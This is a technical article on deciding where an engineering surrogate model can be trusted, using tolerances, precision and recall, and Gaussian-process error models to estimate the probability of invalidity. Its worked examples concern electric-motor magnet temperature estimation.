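# Deciding where a surrogate model can be trusted: Gaussian-process error estimates and misclassification risk

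## Surrogate models, tolerances and regions of validity

A surrogate model is a fast mathematical model that stands in for a slow or expensive computer simulation or physical test. For example, it might replace a fluid-dynamics code that solves for the air flow around a wing. Engineers also call surrogates metamodels or emulators. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) describe them as the standard way to reduce the computation that complex simulators require, from finite-element calculations to agent-based models of epidemics and cities.

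Most surrogates learn from data. An engineer chooses a modest number of inputs across the range of interest, runs the simulator at each and fits a regression model to the results. The fitted model then replaces the simulator in work that needs thousands of evaluations, such as design optimisation. This often reduces computation by several orders of magnitude, according to *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025). In *A differentiable PCA-GPR surrogate framework for full-transient Bayesian inverse uncertainty quantification* (2026), a surrogate for a nuclear thermal-hydraulic simulator reduced computation more than a thousandfold. Its error was below about 2% of each quantity's range on average, and below about 5% on the hardest validation case. A simplified physical model can also serve as a surrogate, with little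 or no learning from data.

Electric car motors are a good example of why engineers need surrogate models. Most electric cars use a permanent magnet synchronous motor, whose magnets can permanently lose their magnetism if they overheat. The magnets sit in the spinning rotor, where temperature sensors are too awkward and costly to install in series production, and detailed heat-flow simulations run too slowly to keep up with a moving car. Kirchgässner, Wallscheid and Böcker (2020), in *Data-Driven Permanent Magnet Temperature Estimation in Synchronous Motors with Supervised Machine Learning*, therefore put a 50 kW motor on a test bench, fitted its rotor with thermocouples and a wireless transmitter, and recorded 139 hours of operation. They trained models to predict the magnet temperature from signals already available in a car, such as coolant temperature, current, voltage and speed. The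 instrumented motor is the reference, meaning the slow or costly simulation or experiment against which engineers judge the surrogate.

Physical experiments to validate such a model are often slow and expensive too, as Lämmle, Stecher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Batch active learning for reliability-based model validation*. The paper's final case is also a temperature model for an electric motor. An engineer can make only a few dozen or a few hundred reference runs, and has to judge from them where the surrogate is good enough.

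### Average accuracy and local accuracy

Engineers usually report a surrogate's quality as a single number, such as the mean squared error or the coefficient of determination, R². The mean squared error averages the squared errors over a set of test inputs. R² compares that error with the spread of the reference outputs and equals 1 for a perfect model. Company announcements tend to be less precise. ZF, a German car-parts supplier, reports that its learned motor-temperature model's predictions deviate "by only a few degrees" from measured values. Engineers cannot determine the error at a particular operating point from any of these statements.

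Kirchgässner and colleagues also published each model's largest error on seven hours of unseen test data. Judging the models by this error changes their ranking, which is visible from just four of the nine.

| Model | R² | Mean absolute error (°C) | Largest error (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.87 | 4.24 | 12.86 |
| Support vector regression | 0.93 | 2.75 | 31.99 |
| Lumped-parameter thermal network | 0.97 | 1.98 | 6.45 |
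| Convolutional neural network | 0.99 | 0.85 | 7.04 |

Support vector regression beats k-nearest neighbours on both averages, but its largest error was 32 °C. If the motor's controller could tolerate an error of 15 °C, k-nearest neighbours would have been adequate throughout the test and support vector regression would not. However, the largest error is a single number for the whole test and does not show where the error occurred. The location matters greatly for a motor, because an error of 10 °C is harmless when the magnet is cold but may destroy the part when the magnet is close to its damage temperature.

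An average error can hide a small region where a surrogate is badly wrong. Suppose a surrogate is wrong by 0.5 °C over 99% of its input range and by 20 °C over the remaining 1%. Its mean squared error is 0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 400, or about 4.25, which gives a root-mean-square error of about 2.06 °C. A second surrogate that is wrong by 2.06 °C everywhere has the same root-mean-square error. An engineer who can tolerate errors up to 5 °C could use the second surrogate anywhere, but the first only outside that 1%.

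A model with a low overall R² can still be worth keeping if it is accurate enough on much of the data. In *Quantifying Local Model Validity using Active Learning*, Lämmle, Bogoclu and colleagues (2024) trained a tree-based model on a public data set with nine inputs and obtained an R² of only about 0.4, which most engineers would call poor. The model still met their tolerance on 78% of the data.

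### Discrepancy, tolerance and the valid region

Write $f_S(x)$ for the surrogate's output at input $x$, and $f_R(x)$ for the output of the reference once measurement noise is set aside. The discrepancy is the difference between them,

$$d(x) = f_S(x) - f_R(x).$$

A negative discrepancy means that the surrogate's output is too low, which for a motor temperature is the dangerous direction. The tolerance $\xi$ is the largest absolute discrepancy that the application can accept. Over a domain $X$ of possible inputs, the valid region is then

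$$V = \{x \in X : |d(x)| \le \xi\},$$

and the validity boundary is the set of inputs where $|d(x)| = \xi$ exactly. Reliability engineers, who study when structures fail, call such a boundary a limit state. These are in substance the definitions of Lämmle and colleagues. A surrogate is globally valid only if $V$ fills the whole of $X$, a much stronger property than being accurate on average.

Because of the absolute value, the boundary has two parts, one where the surrogate is too high by $\xi$ and one where it is too low by $\xi$. The valid region is the overlap of the inputs with $d(x) \le \xi$ and the inputs with $d(x) \ge -\xi$. (The introduction of the 2024 paper prints a union of these two sets, which would contain every input; the formal definition later in the paper is correct.)

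*Uncertainty quantification for data-driven motor drive temperature estimation models* (Gupta, 2026) compares sin(x) with the cubic x − x³/6, which is almost identical to it near zero. If the sine is the reference, the cubic is the surrogate and inputs range from −3 to 3, the discrepancy is −0.008 at x = 1, −0.24 at x = 2 and −1.64 at x = 3. With a tolerance of 0.1, the valid region runs from about −1.67 to 1.67, a little over half of the domain. With a tolerance of 2, the same cubic is valid across the whole domain, so the region of validity depends on the tolerance as well as on the surrogate.

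So the tolerance has to come from the use of the surrogate, which regulators call its context of use. Suppose the magnets withstand 150 °C and the controller starts to reduce the current when the surrogate's output reaches 140 °C. The surrogate can then be up to 10 °C too low before damage begins, so the tolerance is 10 °C. An engineer who instead sets the tolerance from the observed errors learns very little, because if $\xi$ is, for example, the 80th percentile of the absolute errors, the surrogate will be valid on 80% of the tests however bad it is. Lämmle and colleagues choose tolerances in their benchmarks so that each surrogate is valid in some places and invalid in others. That is sensible for comparing methods on problems of suitable difficulty, but tolerances for an application should not be chosen this way.

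Statisticians have often asked instead whether there is any discrepancy at all. In *Statistical Validation of Computer Models*, Li, Zhang and Tuo (2026) test the hypothesis that a computer model and the physical process agree exactly, first over the whole domain and then separately on subregions, since a model may do well globally but fail locally. With enough data, their test will detect any fixed discrepancy, even one far smaller than the user could tolerate. With little data, it may detect nothing, which they interpret only as an absence of detectable discrepancy. They note that whether a detected discrepancy matters depends on its size and on the accuracy the application requires. A tolerance includes that requirement in the definition from the start. An older measure due to Rebba and Mahadevan also uses a tolerance, giving the probability that the difference between model and observation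 stays within it. *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest* (2023) reports that they found hypothesis tests could give inconsistent results about whether a model is valid, while their measure did not.

Other definitions of validity exist. For example, *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)* (2025) counts a surrogate as valid wherever it leads to the same decision as the detailed model.

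### Four outcomes, precision and recall

The valid region is unknown in advance, so a validation method estimates it. The estimate is called the accepted region. Each input can be inside or outside either region, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Surrogate is within tolerance | Surrogate is out of tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| **Method accepts** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **Method rejects** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

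After a false rejection, the user runs the resource-intensive reference or falls back on a cautious default even though the surrogate was accurate enough. A false acceptance leads the user to rely on a result whose error exceeds the application's tolerance. Lämmle and colleagues consider false acceptances more serious in safety-critical work, and most engineers would agree.

Precision and recall summarise how a method performs. Write $A$ for the accepted region and $|\cdot|$ for the size of a region, in practice a count of test points:

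$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap V|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap V|}{|V|}.$$

Precision is the share of the accepted region that is valid, so false acceptances lower it. Recall is the share of the valid region that the method accepts, so false rejections lower it. Many papers combine the two into their harmonic mean, the F1-score, which weights both errors equally and is therefore poorly suited to safety work.

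Suppose that 800 of 1,000 test points are valid, and that a method accepts 700 points, of which 679 are valid. Its precision is 97% and its recall is about 85%. The 21 false acceptances are only 3% of the accepted points, but more than a tenth of the 200 points where the surrogate is out of tolerance. A method that accepted everything would have a precision of 80% and a recall of 100%. A precision figure therefore means little without the share of the domain that is valid. In the benchmarks that Lämmle and colleagues ran on trained surrogates, that share was between 75% and 99%.

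The result also depends on which points are counted. Lämmle and colleagues spread theirs evenly over the domain because they consider every part of it equally important. But a car's motor runs mostly in a small part of its operating range, and a method with excellent precision over the whole range could still perform poorly there.

### Gaussian-process regression

Running the reference at a few dozen inputs gives an engineer the discrepancy only at those inputs. Gaussian-process regression estimates the discrepancy everywhere else. It also gives each estimate a margin of error, which the engineer needs because estimates far from any run are less reliable than those close to one.

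A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Pick any finite set of inputs, and the values of the random function at those inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The analyst specifies the process before seeing data, and this starting distribution is the prior. It needs a mean function, which is often zero, and a kernel $k(x, x')$, which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A common kernel is the squared exponential,

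$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The constant $s$ is the prior standard deviation, which describes how large a discrepancy the analyst expects before any run. The length-scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the function can change as the input moves. Two inputs one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. At three length-scales apart, the correlation is 0.01, so a run at one input gives almost no information about the other.

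Each reference run gives an observed discrepancy $y_i = d(x_i) + e_i$, where $e_i$ is measurement noise with variance $\sigma_e^2$. Let $y$ be the list of observations, $K$ the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of observed inputs, $\mathbf{k}$ the list of kernel values between a new input $x$ and the observed ones, and $I$ the identity matrix. Everything is jointly normal, so the standard rule for conditioning a normal distribution gives the posterior, the distribution that remains once the data are in. With a zero prior mean, its mean and variance at $x$ are

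$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}^{T}(K + \sigma_e^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^{T}(K + \sigma_e^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed discrepancies. The variance is the prior variance minus the amount the observations remove. Once the analyst has fixed the kernel and the noise level, the variance depends only on where the runs were, not on the observed values $y$.

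In the 2024 paper by Lämmle and colleagues, these formulas have the inverse in the wrong place, as $(K^{-1} + \sigma_e^2 I)$ instead of $(K + \sigma_e^2 I)^{-1}$. This is almost certainly a typographical error, because a theorem later in the paper has the correct form and the experiments used an established software library. Li and colleagues, who estimate a discrepancy with kernel ridge regression, a closely related method, also put the inverse around the whole sum.

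Two invented runs on a motor illustrate the formulas. The only input is speed, in thousands of revolutions per minute. The prior standard deviation is 5 °C, the length-scale is 1 and the noise standard deviation is 0.5 °C. The engineer measures a discrepancy of 1 °C at speed 2 and 4 °C at speed 3. Dividing the matrix $K + \sigma_e^2 I$ by $s^2 = 25$ to keep the numbers small gives 1.01 on the diagonal and 0.607 off it.

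| Speed (thousand rpm) | Predicted discrepancy μ (°C) | Standard deviation σ (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

At the two measured speeds the predictions nearly match the observations, and the standard deviation is close to the noise of one reading. Halfway between them it is about twice as large. One length-scale beyond the last run it has jumped to 3.7 °C, and at speed 7 it is back at the prior value of 5 °C, as though nobody had run anything. (The misprinted formula, applied to the same two runs, gives a variance of about −214 at speed 2, which no variance can be.)

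In the last row of the table, the predicted discrepancy of zero at speed 7 is just the prior mean, not evidence that the surrogate is accurate there. Only the standard deviation beside it shows that there are no data. Anyone who accepts the surrogate wherever the predicted discrepancy is small will therefore accept it in places that nobody has tested.

The figures also depend heavily on the kernel. Increasing the length-scale from 1 to 3, with the same two observations, changes the prediction at speed 5 from 0.7 °C (standard deviation 4.9 °C) to 6.3 °C (standard deviation 2.2 °C). With a tolerance of 5 °C, an analyst using a length-scale of 1 would find the surrogate probably valid there, while one using a length-scale of 3 would find it probably invalid. Analysts usually choose the length-scale, the prior standard deviation and the noise level by maximising the likelihood of the observed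 data, but two observations are far too few for that.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

The formulas contain two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, represented by $\sigma_e^2$, is scatter in the data from sensor noise, vibration or small differences between nominally identical parts. Taking more measurements with the same equipment does not make any single reading less noisy. Epistemic uncertainty, measured here by the posterior variance $\sigma^2(x)$, is lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model can reduce. A deterministic simulation has practically no aleatoric uncertainty, but agent-based simulations have a lot, because two runs with identical inputs can give different results. Saves and colleagues warn that standard workflows often cannot separate this scatter from the surrogate's own error.

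Validity depends on the noise-free discrepancy, so the relevant variance is $\sigma^2(x)$. A single new temperature reading would have a larger variance, $\sigma^2(x) + \sigma_e^2$. Repeated runs at one input reduce the uncertainty about the discrepancy there because the noise averages out. In the example, taking four readings at speed 2 instead of one would reduce the standard deviation from 0.5 °C to about 0.25 °C.

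The discrepancy is easy to confuse with the uncertainty about it. Gupta counts the growing gap between the sine and the cubic as epistemic uncertainty, which is reasonable for someone who has only the cubic and wonders how far to trust it. For someone judging validity, the gap is the discrepancy, which is fixed but unknown. Further reference runs reduce the uncertainty about the gap but do not change the gap, so an engineer may become quite certain that a surrogate is wrong by 12 °C.

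### Two roles for a Gaussian process

Gaussian processes have two roles in this field, and papers do not always make clear which is intended. A Gaussian process can itself be the surrogate. The analyst fits it to the simulator's outputs and uses the posterior mean as the prediction, and the same fit gives a standard deviation at every input. The nuclear surrogate that cut computation a thousandfold is of this type. A Gaussian process can also be an error model, fitted to the observed discrepancies of another surrogate, such as a neural network or a set of simplified equations. In *Active-learning-based non-intrusive Model Order Reduction* (2022), a neural network predicts temperatures, for instance in a vacuum furnace, and a Gaussian process trained on the network's errors estimates how far off its predictions are.

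If a Gaussian-process surrogate's own standard deviation is used to judge validity, without a separate error model, the prediction and its margin of error rest on the same data and the same kernel. A good fit then does not guarantee a good margin. In *When Candidate Pools Miss Active Constraints* (2026), a coil-design surrogate reached an average R² of 0.9996 on held-out data. Its intervals of one standard deviation either side contained 74% of the true values, compared with the 68% expected under a normal distribution, and its intervals of two standard deviations contained 91% instead of 95%. The intervals were thus somewhat too wide for ordinary errors and too narrow for the large errors that breach a tolerance. According to the paper, these held-out results also do not certify the surrogate at the boundary of the design space.

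An error model needs reference runs that were not used to train the surrogate. Training a flexible surrogate often brings the discrepancy close to zero at the training inputs, so an error model fitted to those points would be far too optimistic. Lämmle and colleagues therefore build theirs from separate validation data. Their method does not depend on how the surrogate works internally, so the surrogate can be a ridge regression, a random forest or, as in one of their demonstrations, another Gaussian process. They use the error model only to decide where to trust the surrogate. They do not add the predicted discrepancy to its output as a correction, as statisticians often do when they calibrate simulators.

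## Predicting a surrogate's error with a Gaussian process

To map where a surrogate can be trusted, an analyst fits a Gaussian process to the observed discrepancies, then calculates at each input the probability that the absolute discrepancy exceeds the tolerance. The Gaussian process model of error comes from statisticians who calibrate simulators, and the probability of staying within a tolerance from reliability engineers.

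### Correcting a model or judging it

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, wanted better predictions from simulators with unknown parameters. An engineer calibrates such a simulator by adjusting its parameters until the output matches physical measurements. Kennedy and O'Hagan allowed for a simulator that is still wrong at its best setting, and they tried to correct the remaining error. In the form that most later papers use, a measurement at input $x$ is

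$$z(x) = f(x,\theta) + \delta(x) + e,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters, $e$ is measurement noise and $\delta(x)$ is the discrepancy, which has a Gaussian-process prior. This discrepancy is reality minus model, so its sign is the opposite of $d(x)$. The prediction for the physical system is the simulator's output plus the estimated discrepancy.

Critics soon pointed out that the data cannot separate $\theta$ from $\delta$. Suppose a simulator's output is $\theta x$ and the measurements follow $3x$. Then $\theta = 3$ with no discrepancy fits perfectly, but so does $\theta = 2$ with a discrepancy of $x$. More measurements do not help, and the choice between the two explanations depends on the prior on the discrepancy. Kennedy and O'Hagan themselves warned against reading the fitted parameters as true physical values. Tuo and Wu proved in *A theoretical framework for calibration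 in computer models* (2015) that even with unlimited noise-free data, the estimate of $\theta$ can converge to a value that depends on the chosen kernel.

Sung and Tuo, in *A review on computer model calibration*, illustrate the problem with a simulator that cannot match the true curve at any setting. The setting with the smallest squared error over the whole input range is −0.179. From 31 noisy measurements, the Kennedy–O'Hagan method estimates −0.082, while a method designed to find that setting estimates −0.184. Predictions of the physical response are much less affected, because the estimated discrepancy compensates for a poor parameter value. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) justifies this theoretically. The confounding is still a practical concern, and *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) advises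 analysts to use priors that tightly constrain the parameters or the discrepancy.

An engineer who judges a finished surrogate avoids this difficulty because its parameters are already fixed. Only the error function is unknown, and each reference run gives a direct, noisy observation of it. If the engineer retunes the surrogate on the validation runs, the difficulty returns, and those runs are no longer independent evidence about the surrogate's error.

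Correcting a surrogate requires a more accurate error model than judging its validity does. Suppose the tolerance is 5 °C and the error model predicts a discrepancy of 12 °C at some input, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The surrogate is almost certainly invalid there, but subtracting 12 °C from its output would give a usable prediction. For such corrections to be reliable, the error model must be accurate to within the tolerance wherever they are applied. To judge validity, the analyst only needs to know whether the absolute discrepancy exceeds the tolerance, so it hardly matters whether the surrogate is wrong by 12 °C or by 20 °C. Lämmle and colleagues therefore tolerate poor predictions where the error is far from the tolerance, and concentrate their runs near the validity boundary. A corrected surrogate is also a new model that needs its own validation runs. An engineer with plenty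 of runs can use one set to correct the surrogate and another to validate the result.

### The reliability metric

Rebba and Mahadevan (2008), in *Computational methods for model reliability assessment*, treated validation as a limit-state problem, like the problem of finding the probability that a load exceeds a beam's strength. Engineers call their measure, the probability of a difference within tolerance, the reliability metric. Ling and Mahadevan (2012), in *Quantitative model validation techniques*, give a formula for the case where everything is normally distributed. If $b$ is the mean difference and $\sigma_d$ its standard deviation, the metric is

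$$r = \Phi\left(\frac{\xi-b}{\sigma_d}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-\xi-b}{\sigma_d}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The variance $\sigma_d^2$ is the sum of three variances: the scatter of the physical response, the measurement noise and the uncertainty of the model's own prediction.

Ling and Mahadevan also show that a suitable cut-off for $r$ gives the same result as a conventional t-test. The advantage of $r$ is that an engineer can set the cut-off by deciding how probable it should be that the model is within tolerance, whereas a 5% significance level can't be interpreted that way.

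In this form, the metric applies only to tested inputs. Ling and Mahadevan's example is a surrogate for gas damping in microscopic radio-frequency switches. The experimenters tested seven devices at four pressures, five times each, and all 140 measurements had slightly different inputs. Each input therefore had only one measurement, which is too few to estimate scatter. For small samples, Ling and Mahadevan suggest assuming that the physical response scatters as much as the model's prediction does. Their formula also does not apply to a device with dimensions between those tested.

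The error model of Lämmle and colleagues gives a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for the surrogate's error at any input, tested or not.

### The probability of invalidity

At a given input, the error model describes the unknown discrepancy $d$ as normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives a standard normal variable. The discrepancy is therefore below $\xi$ with probability $\Phi((\xi-\mu)/\sigma)$ and below $-\xi$ with probability $\Phi((-\xi-\mu)/\sigma)$. The difference between these two probabilities is the probability that the surrogate is within tolerance, so the probability of invalidity is

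$$p = 1 - \left[\Phi\left(\frac{\xi-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-\xi-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

An equivalent form separates the two ways of being wrong:

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu-\xi}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\left(\frac{-\mu-\xi}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term is the probability that the surrogate overestimates by more than the tolerance, and the second is the probability that it underestimates by more than the tolerance. For a motor temperature, where only an underestimate endangers the magnets, an engineer might use the second term alone or set different tolerances for overestimates and underestimates. Ling and Mahadevan also split the tolerance interval at zero to catch models that are consistently too high or too low.

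The same result follows from the distribution of the absolute discrepancy. If the bell curve for $d$ is drawn on paper and folded at zero, the negative half lands on top of the positive half. Adding the two gives the folded normal distribution, and $p$ is the area beyond $\xi$. Its mean is

$$E|d| = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + \mu\left[2\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)-1\right],$$

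and its variance is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$ minus the square of that mean. (The 2024 paper by Lämmle and colleagues subtracts the square of the mean of $\xi-|d|$ instead, which gives the wrong variance.)

With a tolerance of 1, the formulas give these results:

| Predicted discrepancy μ | Standard deviation σ | Expected absolute discrepancy | Probability of invalidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 4.8% |
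| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 16% |
| 0 | 2 | 1.60 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.33 | 76% |

For the first row, $(1-0.5)/0.3$ is 1.67, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.67 standard deviations with probability 4.8%. The chance of a discrepancy below −1 is negligible, since −1 is five standard deviations below the mean. The second row has the same predicted discrepancy, but its greater uncertainty more than triples the risk. In the third row the predicted discrepancy is zero, but each tail has a probability of about 31%, so the surrogate is more likely to be invalid than valid.

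When the predicted discrepancy is already out of tolerance, more uncertainty lowers the probability of invalidity instead. It falls from 98% in the fourth row to 76% in the fifth, because a wide distribution leaves some chance that the surrogate is valid. Lämmle and colleagues derive the standard deviation at which that chance is greatest. In this example it is about 1.9, and the probability of invalidity there is still about 76%. The probability of invalidity is always above 50% when the predicted discrepancy is outside the tolerance.

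Reliability engineers often work with a limit-state function that is positive when a structure is safe. If that function is normally distributed, they can compute the failure probability from its mean and standard deviation. This shortcut doesn't work here because the corresponding function is $\xi-|d|$, and $|d|$ has a folded distribution, so the function is not normal. For the third row of the table, the shortcut gives 69% instead of 62%. The exact formula is just as easy to compute, so there is no reason to use the approximation.

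The probability of invalidity does not indicate how large an error might be. With a tolerance of 1, a predicted discrepancy of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a probability of 50%, and so does a prediction of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. In the first case the absolute discrepancy is almost certainly below 1.2, which many users could accept. In the second, it has about a 5% chance of exceeding 2.9. An analyst should therefore report the predicted discrepancy and its standard deviation alongside the probability.

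### Signed errors and absolute errors

The Gaussian process should be fitted to the signed discrepancy, even though validity depends only on its absolute value, because the sign carries useful information. Suppose that, in the motor example, the surrogate is 4 °C too low at speed 2 and 4 °C too high at speed 3, and the tolerance is 2 °C. The prior standard deviation is 5 °C, the length-scale is 1 (thousand rpm) and the noise standard deviation is 0.5 °C.

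A model of the signed discrepancy predicts zero at speed 2.5, with a standard deviation of about 1 °C and a probability of invalidity of about 4%. A model of the absolute discrepancy sees 4 °C at both speeds. It predicts 4.4 °C halfway between them and makes the surrogate invalid with 99% probability. If the discrepancy varies continuously, it must pass through zero somewhere between the two speeds, so the surrogate is certainly valid in part of the interval. The model of absolute values would reject it there. (A random forest's output jumps from one value to another, so its discrepancy could leap from −4 °C to 4 °C without passing through zero. Lämmle and colleagues note that a Gaussian process can only approximate such a surface smoothly.)

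The absolute discrepancy also has a sharp corner wherever the signed discrepancy crosses zero, but the squared exponential kernel assumes a smooth function. A normal distribution also assigns probability to negative values, which an absolute discrepancy cannot have. With a zero prior mean, a prior standard deviation of 5 °C and a tolerance of 5 °C, the signed model gives a 32% probability of invalidity far from any run. The model of absolute values gives 16%, because half of its distribution is below zero.

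Noise causes a further bias. If the surrogate is exactly right and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the absolute values of the observed discrepancies average 0.4 °C. Averaging repeated measurements does not remove this bias, whereas the signed discrepancies average out to zero. An analyst should therefore take the absolute value only after fitting the error model, as Lämmle and colleagues do. Fitting absolute values makes sense mainly when the error has no sign, as with the distance between a predicted and an actual position.

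Lämmle and colleagues also tested a variant with two Gaussian processes, one for each side of the tolerance. Both were fitted to the same runs, so the second added no information. This variant did worse than their single model, and they attribute its poor results on one test function to the need to fit two models correctly.

### Using a surrogate's own variance

When the surrogate is itself a Gaussian process, an engineer can use its standard deviation to estimate its error instead of building a separate error model. *Goal-Driven Adaptive Sampling Strategies for Machine Learning Models Predicting Fields* (2026) uses this standard deviation as a local indicator of error. Tootchi and Du (2025), in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates*, warn that treating the surrogate's prediction as exact can lead an engineer to underestimate the probability that a structure fails.

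A surrogate's own standard deviation is therefore much better than no error estimate, but it cannot reveal a systematic error. The surrogate's output is its own best estimate, so the discrepancy it implies is always zero on average. Write $\sigma_S$ for its standard deviation. The probability of invalidity is then

$$p = 2\,\Phi\left(-\frac{\xi}{\sigma_S}\right).$$

With a tolerance of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this gives a probability of 4.6%. If validation runs showed the surrogate was about 0.5 too high in that region, and the error model had the same standard deviation, the probability would be 16%. The value of $\sigma_S$ would not change even if the surrogate agreed very poorly with new reference runs.

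If the engineer trained the surrogate on simulations but needs it to match a physical system, the surrogate's standard deviation describes only its uncertainty about the simulator. A surrogate trained on a simulator that omits a source of heat, for example, will reproduce the omission with a small standard deviation. Discrepancies measured on a real motor include both the surrogate's error and the simulator's, but do not show which is responsible. Ling and Mahadevan say that their experimental data assess only the surrogate, not the simulation behind it.

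### Measurement noise and real scatter

The standard deviation used to calculate the probability of invalidity should not include measurement noise, because validity depends on the noise-free discrepancy. Suppose the tolerance is 1, the predicted discrepancy is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.3, which gives a probability of invalidity of 4.8%. If the noise of a single reading has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the analyst adds its variance, the total standard deviation rises to 0.67 and the probability to 24%. More runs would barely help, because even if the analyst knew that the discrepancy was exactly 0.5, and therefore that the surrogate was valid, the calculation would still give 21%. That figure is the probability that the next reading will differ from the surrogate by more than 1, which depends partly on the sensor's noise.

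The literature is inconsistent about whether to include measurement noise. The variance in Ling and Mahadevan's formula includes it. In their 2024 paper, Lämmle and colleagues state the metric for noisy observations, but a page later they define validity by the noise-free discrepancy, and their benchmarks score the methods against that definition.

Noise still matters, because noisy runs give less information about the discrepancy and so leave $\sigma(x)$ larger. Poor data should reduce confidence in a surrogate, but not every validation measure has this property. *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest* criticises the area metric, which compares the distributions of model outputs and observations, because noisier experiments can make a model look more valid. With an error model, noisier data raise the probability of invalidity at inputs where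 the predicted discrepancy is within tolerance. If the noise is large compared with the tolerance, a realistic number of runs may not locate the validity boundary. Lämmle and colleagues report that their method deteriorates in this case.

Some scatter comes from the physical system rather than the sensor. Nominally identical motors differ slightly in their magnets, windings and cooling, so they reach different temperatures under the same load. A user will encounter this variation however good the thermometer is. Lämmle and colleagues (2026) allow for experimental uncertainties such as material variability and develop separate methods for mean-based and quantile-based validation.

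Mean-based validation compares the surrogate with the average response, while quantile-based validation compares it with a chosen quantile, such as the temperature that only 5% of motors exceed. Suppose a surrogate predicts 120 °C, the tolerance is 10 °C, and motors at this operating point average 124 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C. The surrogate is 4 °C below the average, so it is valid for the mean. But if the temperatures are normally distributed, the hottest 5% of motors exceed 132.2 °C. The surrogate is 12.2 °C below that temperature, so it is invalid for the quantile.

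Real scatter therefore changes the discrepancy the analyst is estimating, and it does not belong in $\sigma$ here either. If the error model's standard deviation is 2 °C for both comparisons, the probability of invalidity is about 0.1% for the mean and 87% for the quantile. More runs would reduce the standard deviation but would not close the 8.2 °C gap between the mean and the quantile.

The choice between the mean and a high quantile depends on who bears the consequences of an error. The mean is adequate for estimating the average energy use of a fleet, but a manufacturer that must protect every motor needs a high quantile. *A General Model Validation and Testing Tool* (2019) similarly describes a version of the reliability metric that compares only the means of model and data, and an expanded version that compares individual outputs.

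Quantiles are harder to estimate. The analyst needs to know how much the response scatters, which usually requires testing several units at the same input. The analyst also has to separate that scatter from sensor noise, and the scatter may vary across the domain. The 2024 method assumes noise of constant variance, although its paper suggests using a second Gaussian process to model how the noise varies.

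### Far from any reference run

As the motor example showed, the predicted discrepancy returns to the prior mean away from the data. With a general prior mean $m(x)$, as in *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis using physics knowledge* (2026), the prediction is

$$\mu(x) = m(x) + \mathbf{k}^{T}(K+\sigma_e^2 I)^{-1}(y-m),$$

where the $m$ in the last bracket lists the prior mean at the observed inputs. Far from every run, the kernel values in $\mathbf{k}$ are almost zero and only $m(x)$ remains. Most analysts set it to zero, which amounts to a prediction that the surrogate is perfect on average wherever nobody has checked it.

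The probability of invalidity is meant to protect against this, because $\sigma(x)$ grows as $\mu(x)$ shrinks. The protection depends on the prior standard deviation $s$. Far from the data, with a zero prior mean, the probability of invalidity settles at

$$p = 2\,\Phi\left(-\frac{\xi}{s}\right),$$

which does not depend on any nearby evidence. The original motor example, with readings of 1 °C at speed 2 and 4 °C at speed 3, shows how much this matters. The tolerance is 5 °C and the length-scale is 1.

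| Speed (thousand rpm) | Probability of invalidity, s = 5 °C | Probability of invalidity, s = 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 2.5 | 0.9% | below 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 30% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 32% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 32% | 1.2% |

With a prior standard deviation of 5 °C, the risk rises quickly beyond the last run and levels off at 32%. With 2 °C, the risk peaks near speed 4, where the reading of 4 °C still raises the prediction, and then falls as that reading's influence weakens. Speed 7, which is untested, therefore appears safer than speed 4. A rule that accepted every input with a probability of invalidity below 5% would reject the surrogate at speed 4 and accept it at speed 7.

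If the prior standard deviation $s$ is below about half the tolerance, the probability of invalidity is under 5% at inputs far from every run. This can easily happen by accident, because analysts usually estimate $s$ from the observed discrepancies, and the estimate will be small if the first twenty runs all fall in a region where the surrogate works well. If the estimate were 1 °C in this example, the probability of invalidity far from the data would be less than one in a million. For the two readings in the table, with the length-scale fixed at 1, maximum likelihood gives an $s$ of about 3 °C and a probability of invalidity of about 10% at speed 7.

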